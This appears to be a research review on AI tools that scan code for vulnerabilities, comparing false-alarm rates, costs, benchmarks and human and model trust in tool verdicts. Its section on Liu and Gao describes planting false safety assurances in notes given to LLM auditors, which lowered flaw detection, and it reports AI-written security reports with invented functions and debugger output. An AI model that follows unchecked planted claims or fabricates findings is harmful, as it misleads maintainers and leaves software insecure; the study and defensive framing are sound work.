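Codex's 9% rate of false findings is based on only 22 findings, 2 of them false, so its long-run rate could plausibly be as high as 30%. Its list is still far easier to work through than Claude Code's, which had 40 false findings and 14 real ones in the same C and C++ code.

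However, 102 of the 729 CodeQL findings that the researchers sampled in C and C++ were real flaws, five times as many as Codex found. Most of these were in one project, the multimedia framework gpac. A developer would have had to read about seven CodeQL findings to reach each real one.

A short list of mostly real findings also does not mean that little else is wrong. In five parts of the Linux kernel, 10 of Codex's 12 findings were real. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a search of the same kernel that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities, each of which would let someone with limited access take full control of a machine. But Li and colleagues had Codex look for one type of weakness in each part of the kernel and never spent more than about $16 on a project, while OpenAI used an unreleased security model and spent $1.2 million.

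### Codex as a judge of its own findings

Checking thousands of findings by hand would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues had Codex inspect the code behind each one and label it real or false. Codex also judged its own 44 findings, which is a reason to doubt its low false discovery rate.

The researchers checked 621 of Codex's labels by hand, taking up to five "real" and five "false" labels for each tool on each project. They agreed with 94% of them. Weighting the sample to match the full set of findings raised the estimated agreement to 98%.

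Codex had no more than five findings with the same label in any project, so this sampling rule should have covered all 44 of its findings. That removes much of the worry about Codex assessing its own work. But the 94% is for all the tools together, and Codex may have judged its own findings more leniently than the others. The checkers may also have been inclined to agree with its verdicts if they knew them. Just three more false findings among Codex's 22 in C and C++ would raise its rate of false findings there from 9% to 23%.

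### Causes of the false alarms

Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 355 findings to work out why tools raise false positives. Codex then sorted all 5,896 false positives into the categories of causes they identified, and people who checked 425 of its answers agreed with 88% of them.

In 63% of cases, the tool mistook a harmless operation for a dangerous one. IRIS, for example, treated Java's `Map.put()`, which only stores a value, as a place where hostile input could do damage. In another 15%, the tool did not follow the code far enough into other functions. Claude Code reported a memory leak in a Linux function that returned without releasing some memory, but the caller released it whenever that happened. In 9%, the tool overlooked a check or a clean-up step.

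These shares mostly reflect the tools that produced the most false positives. IRIS with its original model, GPT-4, produced nearly a third of all false positives, and 88% of those were harmless operations. Claude Code's errors were more evenly spread: 42% harmless operations, 19% code not followed far enough, 18% overlooked checks and 15% paths the program could never take. An LLM tool made this last kind of error in the text editor Vim, which has two versions of a function for destroying a scrollbar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. The tool assumed that the program would call one and then the other, but no build contains both.

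Some false alarms come from project conventions that a developer could explain in a sentence. CodeQL reported 6,345 possible uses of null pointers in gpac, and 4,827 of those reports were false because the functions involved never return a null pointer. A tool that could use this fact would save the team from checking thousands of false reports.

Li and colleagues suggest that Codex was more accurate than Claude Code because it investigated each finding more thoroughly, making 32 tool calls (such as searches and file reads) per finding against Claude Code's 21. However, Claude Code made nearly twice as many calls in total. The difference may simply be that Claude Code has a lower threshold for reporting a suspected vulnerability, which would also fit its higher recall in Java.

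### Microsoft's tests of MDASH

Microsoft first tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver with 21 planted flaws that the company uses to interview security researchers. Microsoft had never published the code, so no model could have learned the answers in training. MDASH found all 21 flaws and reported no false positives in that run. However, high precision is much easier to achieve on this driver than on ordinary code, because flaws are far more common in it.

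The next test ran MDASH on old versions of two heavily reviewed Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over the previous five years. It found 96% of the 28 flaws in the logging driver clfs.sys and all 7 in the network driver tcpip.sys. Microsoft cautions that these results do not predict how many of the next flaws the system will find. With only seven cases, a tool that finds 65% of such flaws on average would still find all seven about one time in 20.

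Microsoft's engineers also gave MDASH a plug-in for building log files that can trigger flaws in clfs.sys, and they credit it with part of the result. They had designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. If those vulnerabilities included the test cases, the recall figures overstate MDASH's ability. The figures cover only recall, so they don't show how many false alarms MDASH raised.

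New discoveries are stronger evidence that MDASH is useful. Microsoft's security update of May 2026 fixed 16 vulnerabilities that its engineers had found with MDASH, four of them critical. The June update fixed ten more, two of them with a CVSS score of 9.8, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*. Years of expert review had not caught these flaws. But a list of fixed vulnerabilities includes only findings that turned out to be real, so it cannot show the false discovery rate.

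### CyberGym: reproducing a described flaw

Microsoft's best-known scores come from CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the default version, the tool receives the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. One flaw is described as a stack buffer overflow that occurs because the program does not check the output size after finding a tag. CyberGym therefore tests whether a tool can locate and reproduce a flaw that has already been described to it.

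| Date (2026) | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May | MDASH | 88.45% |
| June | MDASH, rebuilt, with the same models | 96.5% |
| July | MDASH with a new small model and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% |
| July | Four other models | 83.2% to 85.6% |

The July scores come from *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026). The June score counts any crash as a success, even one caused by a different flaw from the one described. Microsoft reported the May score only as a success rate, so part of the rise may come from a difference in how successes were counted.

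The task description helps the tool a lot in finding the right code. In May, 82% of the failures in which MDASH searched the wrong part of the code were on tasks with vague descriptions that named no file or function. A team scanning its own code has no description to give the tool.

Microsoft traced each of the 52 misses in June to a stage. In 8 cases the scan did not find the flaw, and in 34 the system could not build a working input, often because the program accepted only complicated formats such as fonts or video. In the other 10, the scan found the real flaw but the validating agents rejected it as a false positive. Such rejections were rare, at 10 out of some 1,500, but they show how a filter can go wrong. In one case, the scanning agent's report vaguely described a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" released some memory, and the validators found no path on which that happened.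 GPT-5.5, a newer model, identified the line that released the memory, which gave the validators something specific to check.

With newer models, MDASH solved between 19 and 23 of the 52 tasks it had missed with older models. Microsoft projected a score of about 98%, assuming the newer models would also solve every task the older ones had. CyberGym scores now have little room to improve. The benchmark also cannot measure false alarms on sound code, because every task contains a vulnerability.

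### How both sets of results can be true

A tool can easily have both high recall and a high false discovery rate. Claude Code found 82% of the known Java flaws, but 82% of what it reported in live Java code was false. Microsoft's headline figures mostly measure recall or the reproduction of known flaws, while the most discouraging figures from Li and colleagues measure false alarms.

The tools also started with different amounts of information. On CyberGym, MDASH was told that a flaw existed and roughly what it was. In the live projects, Codex and Claude Code had to search up to six million lines of code, most of it presumably sound, in only about 15 minutes per project. On the Windows components, MDASH had agents and a plug-in that experts had prepared. When Li and colleagues gave the two general agents only a list of memory functions, their recall on leaks rose to 90% and 96%, close to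 MDASH's 96% on clfs.sys. Much of the gap in recall may therefore come from preparation.

Running the program explains some of the difference in false alarms, because a crash shows that a flaw is real, while two models that only read the code could disagree about it indefinitely. But this works best for flaws that cause crashes. CyberGym takes all its tasks from OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects, so running the program can reveal the flaws in them. Many of the Java flaws in the other study, such as path traversal, don't necessarily cause a crash.

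Microsoft also sells security products built on MDASH and chose which tests to publish. Its results show what a well-prepared system can do on code its owners know well. A team that installs a general agent and gives it a short prompt will probably get results closer to those of Li and colleagues, though newer models may do better.

### What a scan costs

Traditional analysers charge nothing per scan beyond the computer time. For LLM tools, Li and colleagues recorded the fees and running time on the live projects:

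| Tool | Average fee per project | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | $5.38 | 15 minutes |
| Claude Code | $9.67 | 13 minutes |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | $2.02 | 36 minutes |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | $85 | 3.3 hours |
| LLMDFA with GPT-5.4 | $58 | 25 hours |
| CodeQL | none | 21 minutes |
| Semgrep | none | under 1 minute |

The most expensive single scan, by RepoAudit with an older Claude model, cost $1,248. A tool that takes a day to run is too slow for checking merge requests. The general agents are fast and cheap enough to scan a whole project before each release. If a team scanned the whole project for each of 50 merge requests a day, it would spend about $270 daily on Codex or $480 on Claude Code, mostly to re-examine unchanged code.

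Checking the findings costs far more than producing them. The fees are about $3.70 per real vulnerability for Codex and $8.30 for Claude Code. Adding the cost of checking each finding, which is $36 by the Contrast Security estimate used earlier, raises the totals to about $49 and $177. Claude Code's cost rises more because people have to check nearly four false findings for each real one.

OpenAI's Linux run was in a different price range, at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability, according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. That price included a working attack and a proposed patch for each flaw, in some of the most closely examined code in the world. It covers only model fees, not the time kernel developers must spend reviewing the patches.

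Giving the easy work to a small model can cut fees. In June, Microsoft (2026) described MDASH's choice of models as a trade-off between speed, recall and cost. In July, Suleyman and Gallot reported that a small security model could handle up to 90% of the system's tasks, leaving the hardest to GPT-5.4. This halved the cost compared with Microsoft's previous best combination and left the CyberGym score nearly unchanged.

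### Using an LLM to filter another tool's alarms

A team that already runs a traditional analyser can instead use an LLM to sort through the analyser's findings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's own analyser scans every commit, and developers have to review each alarm, which takes about ten minutes. A second person then rechecks any alarm that the first reviewer called false.

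The researchers collected 433 alarms from the company's advertising software. They used the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, by which 105 alarms were real and 328 were false. The alarms covered three kinds of bug: use of null pointers, access beyond the end of an array, and division by zero. Some of these bugs would be vulnerabilities, and others would only cause crashes.

Asking a model about each alarm with a basic prompt did not work well. Depending on the model, this removed between 26% and 52% of the false alarms but also dismissed between 16% and 38% of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, first uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug. LLM agents then look through the surrounding code to decide whether those conditions can all hold at once. The researchers ran each query three times and took the majority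 answer.

| Model used in LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 98% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |

Filtering with Claude Opus 4, now an old model, cut the queue from 433 alarms to about 111 and raised the share that were real from 24% to 83%. At ten minutes per alarm, one round of review would take about 19 hours instead of 72. The filter cost 12 cents and took 17 seconds per alarm.

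It also dismissed 13 real bugs, about 4% of the alarms it discarded. With the costs assumed earlier, a team should close a finding unread only if it has less than a 0.2% chance of being real, and 4% is 20 times that limit. The share would be lower across all of Tencent's alarms, more than 90% of which the researchers estimate are false, but it would still be above 1%. Even a filter that removes nearly all false alarms is therefore better suited to ranking alarms for review than to closing them unread.

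Companies expect such a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. No version of LLM4PFA did, so Du and colleagues similarly propose that it replace one of the two rounds of human review. The cases that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements, so a team could send alarms in long, heavily branched functions straight to a person. The filter also cannot recover bugs that the original analyser missed.

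Du and colleagues report that the models' explanations of their verdicts cut review time from about ten minutes per alarm to three. The researchers consider even partly wrong explanations helpful, because they direct the reviewer to the right part of the code. But a reviewer who spends three minutes on an alarm may be checking the model's argument instead of the code, and would then be less likely to notice when the model has dismissed a real bug.

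## Experiments on trust in a tool's verdict, by models and by developers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It leads to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, for instance by closing a real finding because the tool labeled it harmless. It also leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem that the tool did not flag. People can also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call disuse, and ignore a useful tool, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

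LLMs can make the same mistakes when they work from another tool's output. They are easier to test than people because a researcher can show a model the same function several times with different advice.

### False assurances and false alarms

Many security pipelines pass a static analyser's output to an LLM and ask it for a verdict. To see what happens when that output is wrong, Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of flawed and fixed C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, using eleven model configurations from four Chinese vendors. Their own analyser listed which checks protected each risky operation in a function, such as reading from an array, and which checks were missing.

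The researchers then falsified some of the notes, claiming either that a flawed function contained the check it lacked (a false assurance) or that a fixed function lacked the check it contained (a false alarm). One false assurance cited line 12 as the place where the program tests a number before using it, but line 12 was only `return -1;`. The model had the whole function, so it could have caught the error by reading that line.

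Any note, true or false, can draw a model's attention to the lines that matter. Liu and Gao therefore compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations. These are the results for the first four configurations:

| Model | Flaws found with true notes | Flaws found with false assurances | Fixed functions cleared with true notes | Fixed functions cleared with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
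| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with true notes. The result for deepseek-v4-pro rests on 29 functions and could be chance. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and raised it in two.

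Accuracy alone understates the effect on some models. If a model flags nearly everything, as qwen-plus did, it will flag most flawed functions whatever the notes claim. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)].

The first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers fixed ones. If a model follows both kinds of false note equally, A is zero. Across the seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average A was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). The researchers wrote down this hypothesis before running those seven models, so the result is more convincing than one noticed afterwards.

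The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On a fresh set of 300 pairs, false assurances lowered qwen-plus's score by 11 points and deepseek-chat's by only 6, which could be chance. Across all the functions each model saw, both lost 8 points. The researchers invented the notes. The models also saw only single functions, so an agent that can search a repository might do better. On the other hand, reading the function was enough to expose every false assurance in the experiment, and a real analyser's mistake may be much harder to spot.

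True notes helped little. Accuracy rose by 2 points for the two DeepSeek models that Liu and Gao tested with and without a full set of true notes, and that rise could be due to chance. On these figures, a team that passes an analyser's guarantees to an LLM can lose much more accuracy from wrong guarantees than it gains from correct ones.

### Why the assurances went unchecked

When a note raised a false alarm that a check was missing, the models usually went to the line it cited, found the check and dismissed the note. They more often repeated a false assurance that a check was present and moved on to other operations. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. One model, qwen-plus, disputed more of the false assurances (45%) than of the false alarms (36%).

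False assurances may be harder to disprove than false alarms, since the model has to establish that something is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the claims again and asked it only to check them against the code. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the model could usually identify a false assurance when asked to check it, but during the audits it mostly had not checked.

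In the same test, the model also rejected 45% of the true warnings about missing checks, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Its readiness to dispute alarms was partly a general scepticism about them, which helps it reject false alarms but also makes it dismiss real ones. This particularly matters for teams that use an LLM to filter an analyser's alarms, as in the Tencent trial, where the filter dismissed at least 12% of the real bugs.

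Other text around the code, such as the comments mentioned earlier, can also sway a model's verdict, although results for the leading models conflict.

### Checking the notes in a separate step

The simplest remedy would be a better prompt. Liu and Gao tried rewording each assurance as a claim for the model to verify. On new functions, the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found despite false assurances rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. The rise was larger, from 64% to 82%, on the functions they had used to pick this wording as the best of four. A team that tries several prompts on a small set of examples and keeps the best one will likewise tend to overestimate how well it works.

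Other changes to the notes did no better. Printing the cited source line beside each note made no difference, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all the assurances didn't help either, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true.

Separating the checking from the verdict worked. In the first call, the model compares each claim in the notes with the code. In the second, it audits the function using the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On 300 previously unused pairs, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found despite false assurances from 54% to 66%, and it did no harm when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the share rose from 78% to 84% and recall with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

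In an earlier round, when the researchers did not list the contradicted claims in the second call, the gain was about half as large. The method doubles the number of calls, so a team might reserve it for the guarantees that would do the most damage if wrong, such as a note that an attacker cannot reach a piece of code.

### Developers with a noisy tool

Experiments with people are smaller, and few test security verdicts directly. In *Closing the Gap*, the study that came closest to ordinary use, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) built DeepVulGuard, an add-on for a code editor. A learned classifier flags suspicious code, then GPT-4 decides whether each alert is real, explains it, and proposes a fix if the developer asks for one.

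On a benchmark of 380 Python examples, the tool had 80% precision and 32% recall. The researchers considered that precision good enough to try the tool on real users, since earlier work suggested that most developers tolerate a tool if no more than a fifth of its alerts are false. Seventeen developers at Microsoft then ran it on projects they worked on, for about half an hour each. They scanned 1.7 million lines of code and got 170 alerts and 50 proposed fixes.

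They gave detailed reactions to 51 of the alerts and found 18% of those useful. In about half of the 51, the tool lacked context. For example, it warned that an attacker could redirect users to a malicious site, but the developer knew that the web address came from an internal database that outsiders could not change. In another 31%, the tool misidentified a harmless pattern as a dangerous one, such as an ordinary fixed string as a password.

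Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the drop from the benchmark to differences in programming languages and vulnerability types, and to benchmark examples that fit inside one function. It probably also contributed that vulnerabilities are rare in working code.

The fixes were little better. Of the 24 that the developers judged, 75% were unusable without changes. Some left the flaw in place or broke the program. Others were correct but did not use the project's own routines for cleaning input, so the developer would have had to rewrite the fixes.

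Of the participants, 53% said they trusted the alerts, and 30% volunteered that repeated false positives had made them lose trust in the tool. Yet ten participants (59%) wanted to keep using it. More than half of the participants had experience building static analysis tools, so they may have been more patient with false alarms than most developers, or better at spotting them.

The study can't show whether the developers trusted the tool too much or too little, because only they judged their alerts. If they rejected some real flaws as false, nobody would have known. One developer agreed that a file containing a secret key was a vulnerability but dismissed the alert anyway, reasoning that anyone who could read the file could already read everything else. That may well have been sensible.

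Disuse is hard to detect because it looks like good judgement most of the time. In the earlier example, the tool reported 538 findings, of which 40 were real. A developer who dismissed them all unread would be right 93% of the time, and so would see little reason to change day to day, but would miss all 40 vulnerabilities.

### Looking where the tool points

Studying errors of omission requires a different kind of experiment, in which the researchers know what there is to find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in small programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, and had 29 developers write 72 reviews of the programs. The developers worked with no help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared that last kind of review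 themselves but presented it as automatic.

On average, reviewers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Those who started from an automatic review commented mostly on the lines it named, while those who worked without help commented on widely varying parts of a program. With GPT-4's help, reviewers reported more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they reported did not rise, and they were no more confident in their reviews.

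Even with the complete list of planted problems, the reviewers took as long as those without help, since they had to understand each comment and check it in the code. This is reassuring because it suggests that they did not simply copy the list, but they did less searching of their own.

One would expect that pattern to produce errors of omission, but the study did not show that such errors became more common, because reviewers with and without GPT-4's help found similar numbers of serious problems. The programs were also short, at 528 lines or fewer, and most of the problems concerned general quality. A reviewer looking for a vulnerability that depends on several files would have many more places to overlook.

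### Explanations change trust and agreement differently

An explanation might help a developer judge a verdict, or it might only make the verdict more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants nine real changes to a Python project, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it. Each participant saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with reasons added, and three with reasons and detailed notes on particular lines of code.

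| What participants saw | Stated trust (out of 5) | Agreed with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and notes on the code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

Participants said they trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanation, but they followed it most often when it gave brief reasons. Two differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons: the fullest explanation produced more trust than no explanation, and brief reasons produced more agreement than no explanation. The differences in time could be due to chance.

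The AI's recommendation always matched the project's own decision, so any disagreement with it counted as a mistake. People who saw only the recommendation rejected it a third of the time. The experiment therefore measured how often people reject good advice, but not whether explanations help them catch bad advice or make them more likely to accept it.

Reading the AI's reasoning closely sometimes led people to the wrong decision. One participant, who saw the fullest explanation, thought the AI's argument contradicted its recommendation to reject a change, and so accepted a change that the project had rejected. If the recommendation had been wrong, the same close reading might have caught the error. Gao and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that mixes right and wrong recommendations at each level of explanation.

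The nine changes involved issues such as naming, efficiency and correctness. Only about half the participants were working developers. A programming error also made some changes appear more often with one level of explanation than another, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves.

### Secure coding with an AI assistant

Two studies from 2026 measured security more directly, though the developers in them wrote code with AI rather than judging a tool's findings. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 freelance developers to build part of a small website with a login page and a list of links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then checked each working solution for five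 common weaknesses and gave a point for each one avoided.

The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, although a modest benefit remains possible. AI users were less likely to store passwords insecurely (19%, against 40% of those without AI) or to leave an SQL injection flaw (about 10%, against 21%). But around 95% of each group left the site open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend.

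Participants were far more confident than these scores justified. On average their code avoided only about two of the five weaknesses, yet on a seven-point scale they rated the security of their own solutions at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. AI can't be the main cause of this overconfidence, because the group without it was almost as confident. Gemini users gave a lower rating, just over 4 out of 7, for their trust in the tool to write secure code.

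Jost and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether AI assistants make code less secure. In one, 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code when they had an assistant. In another, 58 students with an assistant produced at most 10% more security bugs than those without. The tools and tasks differed, and all these assistants are now old.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 15 professional engineers about security and AI, 14 of whom were then observed doing a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the interviews, most rated their trust in AI's output between 4 and 7 out of 10, and many said they reviewed it carefully. In the task that followed, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out.

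One of the two engineers noticed that the AI's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have changed someone else's profile by sending a different number. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a risk of denial-of-service attacks that the engineer had not considered.

The study had no comparison group without AI, so it doesn't show that AI made these engineers less careful. Developers often overlook security when nobody asks for it. One participant also said they would not have accepted the same output at work. Still, the contrast between what participants said and did is hard to dismiss, especially because the interview had just reminded them about security.

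Jost and colleagues found that developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, though the relationship was weak. In the other study, engineers who had started work before AI tools were common did no better than those who started later. But these engineers had only one to five years of experience, and only two of the 14 participants succeeded, too few to show much about who succeeds.

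### What developers say about AI's work

In surveys, developers report being warier of AI's code changes than of people's. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they review both. About 65% said they initially trust AI's changes less, and 61% said they demand more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI's change and 19% would block a person's.

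Behaviour in experiments doesn't follow these answers closely. Rahman and colleagues describe a trial by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code labelled as human or AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds for security, reviewers are most likely to approve bad changes to complex code, where flaws are hardest to see, whoever wrote it.

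In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI had written both, and let them choose again. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the patch they believed was human, and a few admitted the bias. Their distrust had nothing to do with the patch's quality, so it would not have protected them from a bad one.

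### How much of this applies to security verdicts

To measure reliance properly, researchers need to give people both right and wrong verdicts and know which are which. They can then calculate two separate rates:

- over-reliance: the share of wrong verdicts that people accept
- under-reliance: the share of right verdicts that people reject.

A single agreement rate combines acceptance of right verdicts with acceptance of wrong ones. If 80% of a tool's verdicts are right, a developer who accepts every verdict has an agreement rate of 100%, and one who accepts only the right verdicts has a rate of 80%. A reader can't tell from those rates alone which developer is safer to rely on.

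Liu and Gao gave models both true and false notes about vulnerabilities, but none of these security studies did the equivalent with developers. Steenhoek and colleagues did not independently check whether the alerts were correct, and the two Gemini studies tested the writing of code. The evidence is still indirect, but it is plausible that developers, like most of the models, examine a warning more closely than a clean result, since only a warning requires them to interrupt their work and respond.

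Developers often receive assurances that code is safe without noticing. A scanner that flags three functions in a change implies that the rest are safe, and the reviewers in the study by Tufano and colleagues focused mostly on what the automatic review had named. A team can test its own reviewers with little effort by taking a few past changes that contained known vulnerabilities and comparing how many the reviewers catch with and without a clean scan result attached.

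### Remedies for over-reliance

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of letting AI write code from plain-language requests, reports that the most common remedy is a warning in the tool that AI suggestions may be wrong. Evidence on how well warnings work is mixed. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers often trusted insecure suggestions from ChatGPT, but security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues review earlier studies in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) and report that over-reliance persists even with explicit warnings. Both findings could be true, since a warning can reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. But a general warning doesn't help developers tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears beside both.

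Explanations can make people rely too much on a tool's verdict. Liu and Gao cite research that found this effect in other kinds of decision. In the code review experiment, explanations raised stated trust, but nobody tested their effect when the advice was wrong. Explanations also have to be short enough for developers to read. Of the comments that Microsoft's developers made about DeepVulGuard's explanations, 42% were complaints that they were too wordy, and one developer admitted to usually reading only a line or two.

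Explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out alone, according to other research that Liu and Gao cite. The best such evidence for an alarm is an input that triggers the flaw, because running the code on it takes less effort than following an argument about how the code works.

An assurance is harder to support, because no single input can show that a flaw is absent. The closest substitute is to name the line that makes the code safe, so that the reader can look at it. For the online shop, that would be the line that passes the customer's name separately from the query. This only works if someone looks. Liu and Gao's models had the contradicting line printed beside the false note but did not use it until a separate step required them to check. People may behave differently, but a review form that requires the reviewer to name the line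 that prevents the attack is safer than one that only displays the line.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the tool's answer. Liu and Gao report that, in research on AI-assisted decisions outside software, this reduced over-reliance. They tested a version for models, with mixed results. When deepseek-chat audited each function without notes and then reconsidered with them, its accuracy rose by 5 points with a full set of true notes. Accuracy also rose by about 5 points with false assurances, but that gain could be due to chance.

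Developers who reach their own decision before seeing the tool's findings should make fewer errors of omission in particular, because those findings can't steer their search of the code. None of these experiments with developers tested this. The reviewer has to do a full review without help, but this may add less time than it seems, since the reviewers whom Tufano and colleagues studied saved no time by starting from an automatic review. A team could begin with changes to login, payment and permission code, where a missed flaw would do the most damage.

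## What maintainers and companies report from AI scanning in use

Maintainers who deal with AI findings every week report that the tools now find real flaws in some of the most heavily examined software. They also report that most of the findings labelled as vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs, and that telling the two apart takes more time than they have. We start with the curl project because it has published more about this than any other.

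### Invented reports at curl

For more than six years, curl paid rewards to people who reported vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that passes such reports to a program's owners. Six years in, Stenberg counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities, and another 104 described bugs with no security consequence. The team had marked 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. The team found the rest not applicable for other reasons.

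The slop increased sharply during 2025. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which Stenberg again published as bagder, collects examples such as a supposed buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. In the October 2026 talk, Stenberg described a slop report in which the named function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugger output was made up. Anyone could produce such a report with a single prompt, but someone at curl had to look for the function and try to cause the crash before rejecting it.

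On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived at first, although some slop soon arrived there too, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. In March the project returned to HackerOne because GitHub had not worked well enough. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was "not a problem anymore" from then on.

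Ending the rewards may have helped, but better models probably helped more. The number of reports doubled again after the rewards ended. Stenberg also polled other open-source projects, and daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of the same post, says that dozens of them, including Linux, Firefox and Django, had seen the same change.

### Accurate reports, mostly of ordinary bugs

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026, quoted in Willison, 2026). By the autumn, every report showed signs of AI use.

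The table compares the bounty years with 2026 and with one batch of findings that Anthropic sent in November. The 2026 column combines figures from different months, so its last entry is approximate.

| | First six years of the bounty | Reports in 2026 | Anthropic's batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 15% | 15–16% | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 20% | 43% | 80% |
| Neither | 65% | about 40% | 9% |

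The share of reports to curl that were confirmed as vulnerabilities was about the same in 2026 as in the bounty years, when people did most of the searching. But well over half of the 2026 reports identified something wrong in the code, compared with about a third before. Curl also received so many more reports that by November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, more than in the first six years of the bounty.

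Many of the other reports describe what Stenberg calls "crazy" sequences of calls or combinations of options, which make curl misbehave but which no real application is likely to use. Others describe behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. Both models and people have trouble telling vulnerabilities from problems like these. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then deciding that it was only a bug.

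### Forty-five findings in one email

Anthropic's batch came from OSS Scanner, a free service the company opened in October 2026. It scans open-source projects that sign up and sends them the results without human review. curl joined at the end of October and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. The model had rated one of them medium and the rest low.

Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five of the findings to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A team that applied such patches without reading them could make its program less secure.

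The precision of this batch was 91% if any real problem in the code counts (41 of 45 findings), but 11% if only vulnerabilities count (5 of 45). Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so a year earlier it might have accepted a few more of the 45 as vulnerabilities.

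Most of the 45 findings came with an input that reproduced the problem, and many had a proposed patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. Stenberg considers the flaws so trivial that curl may leave the programme if later batches are similar.

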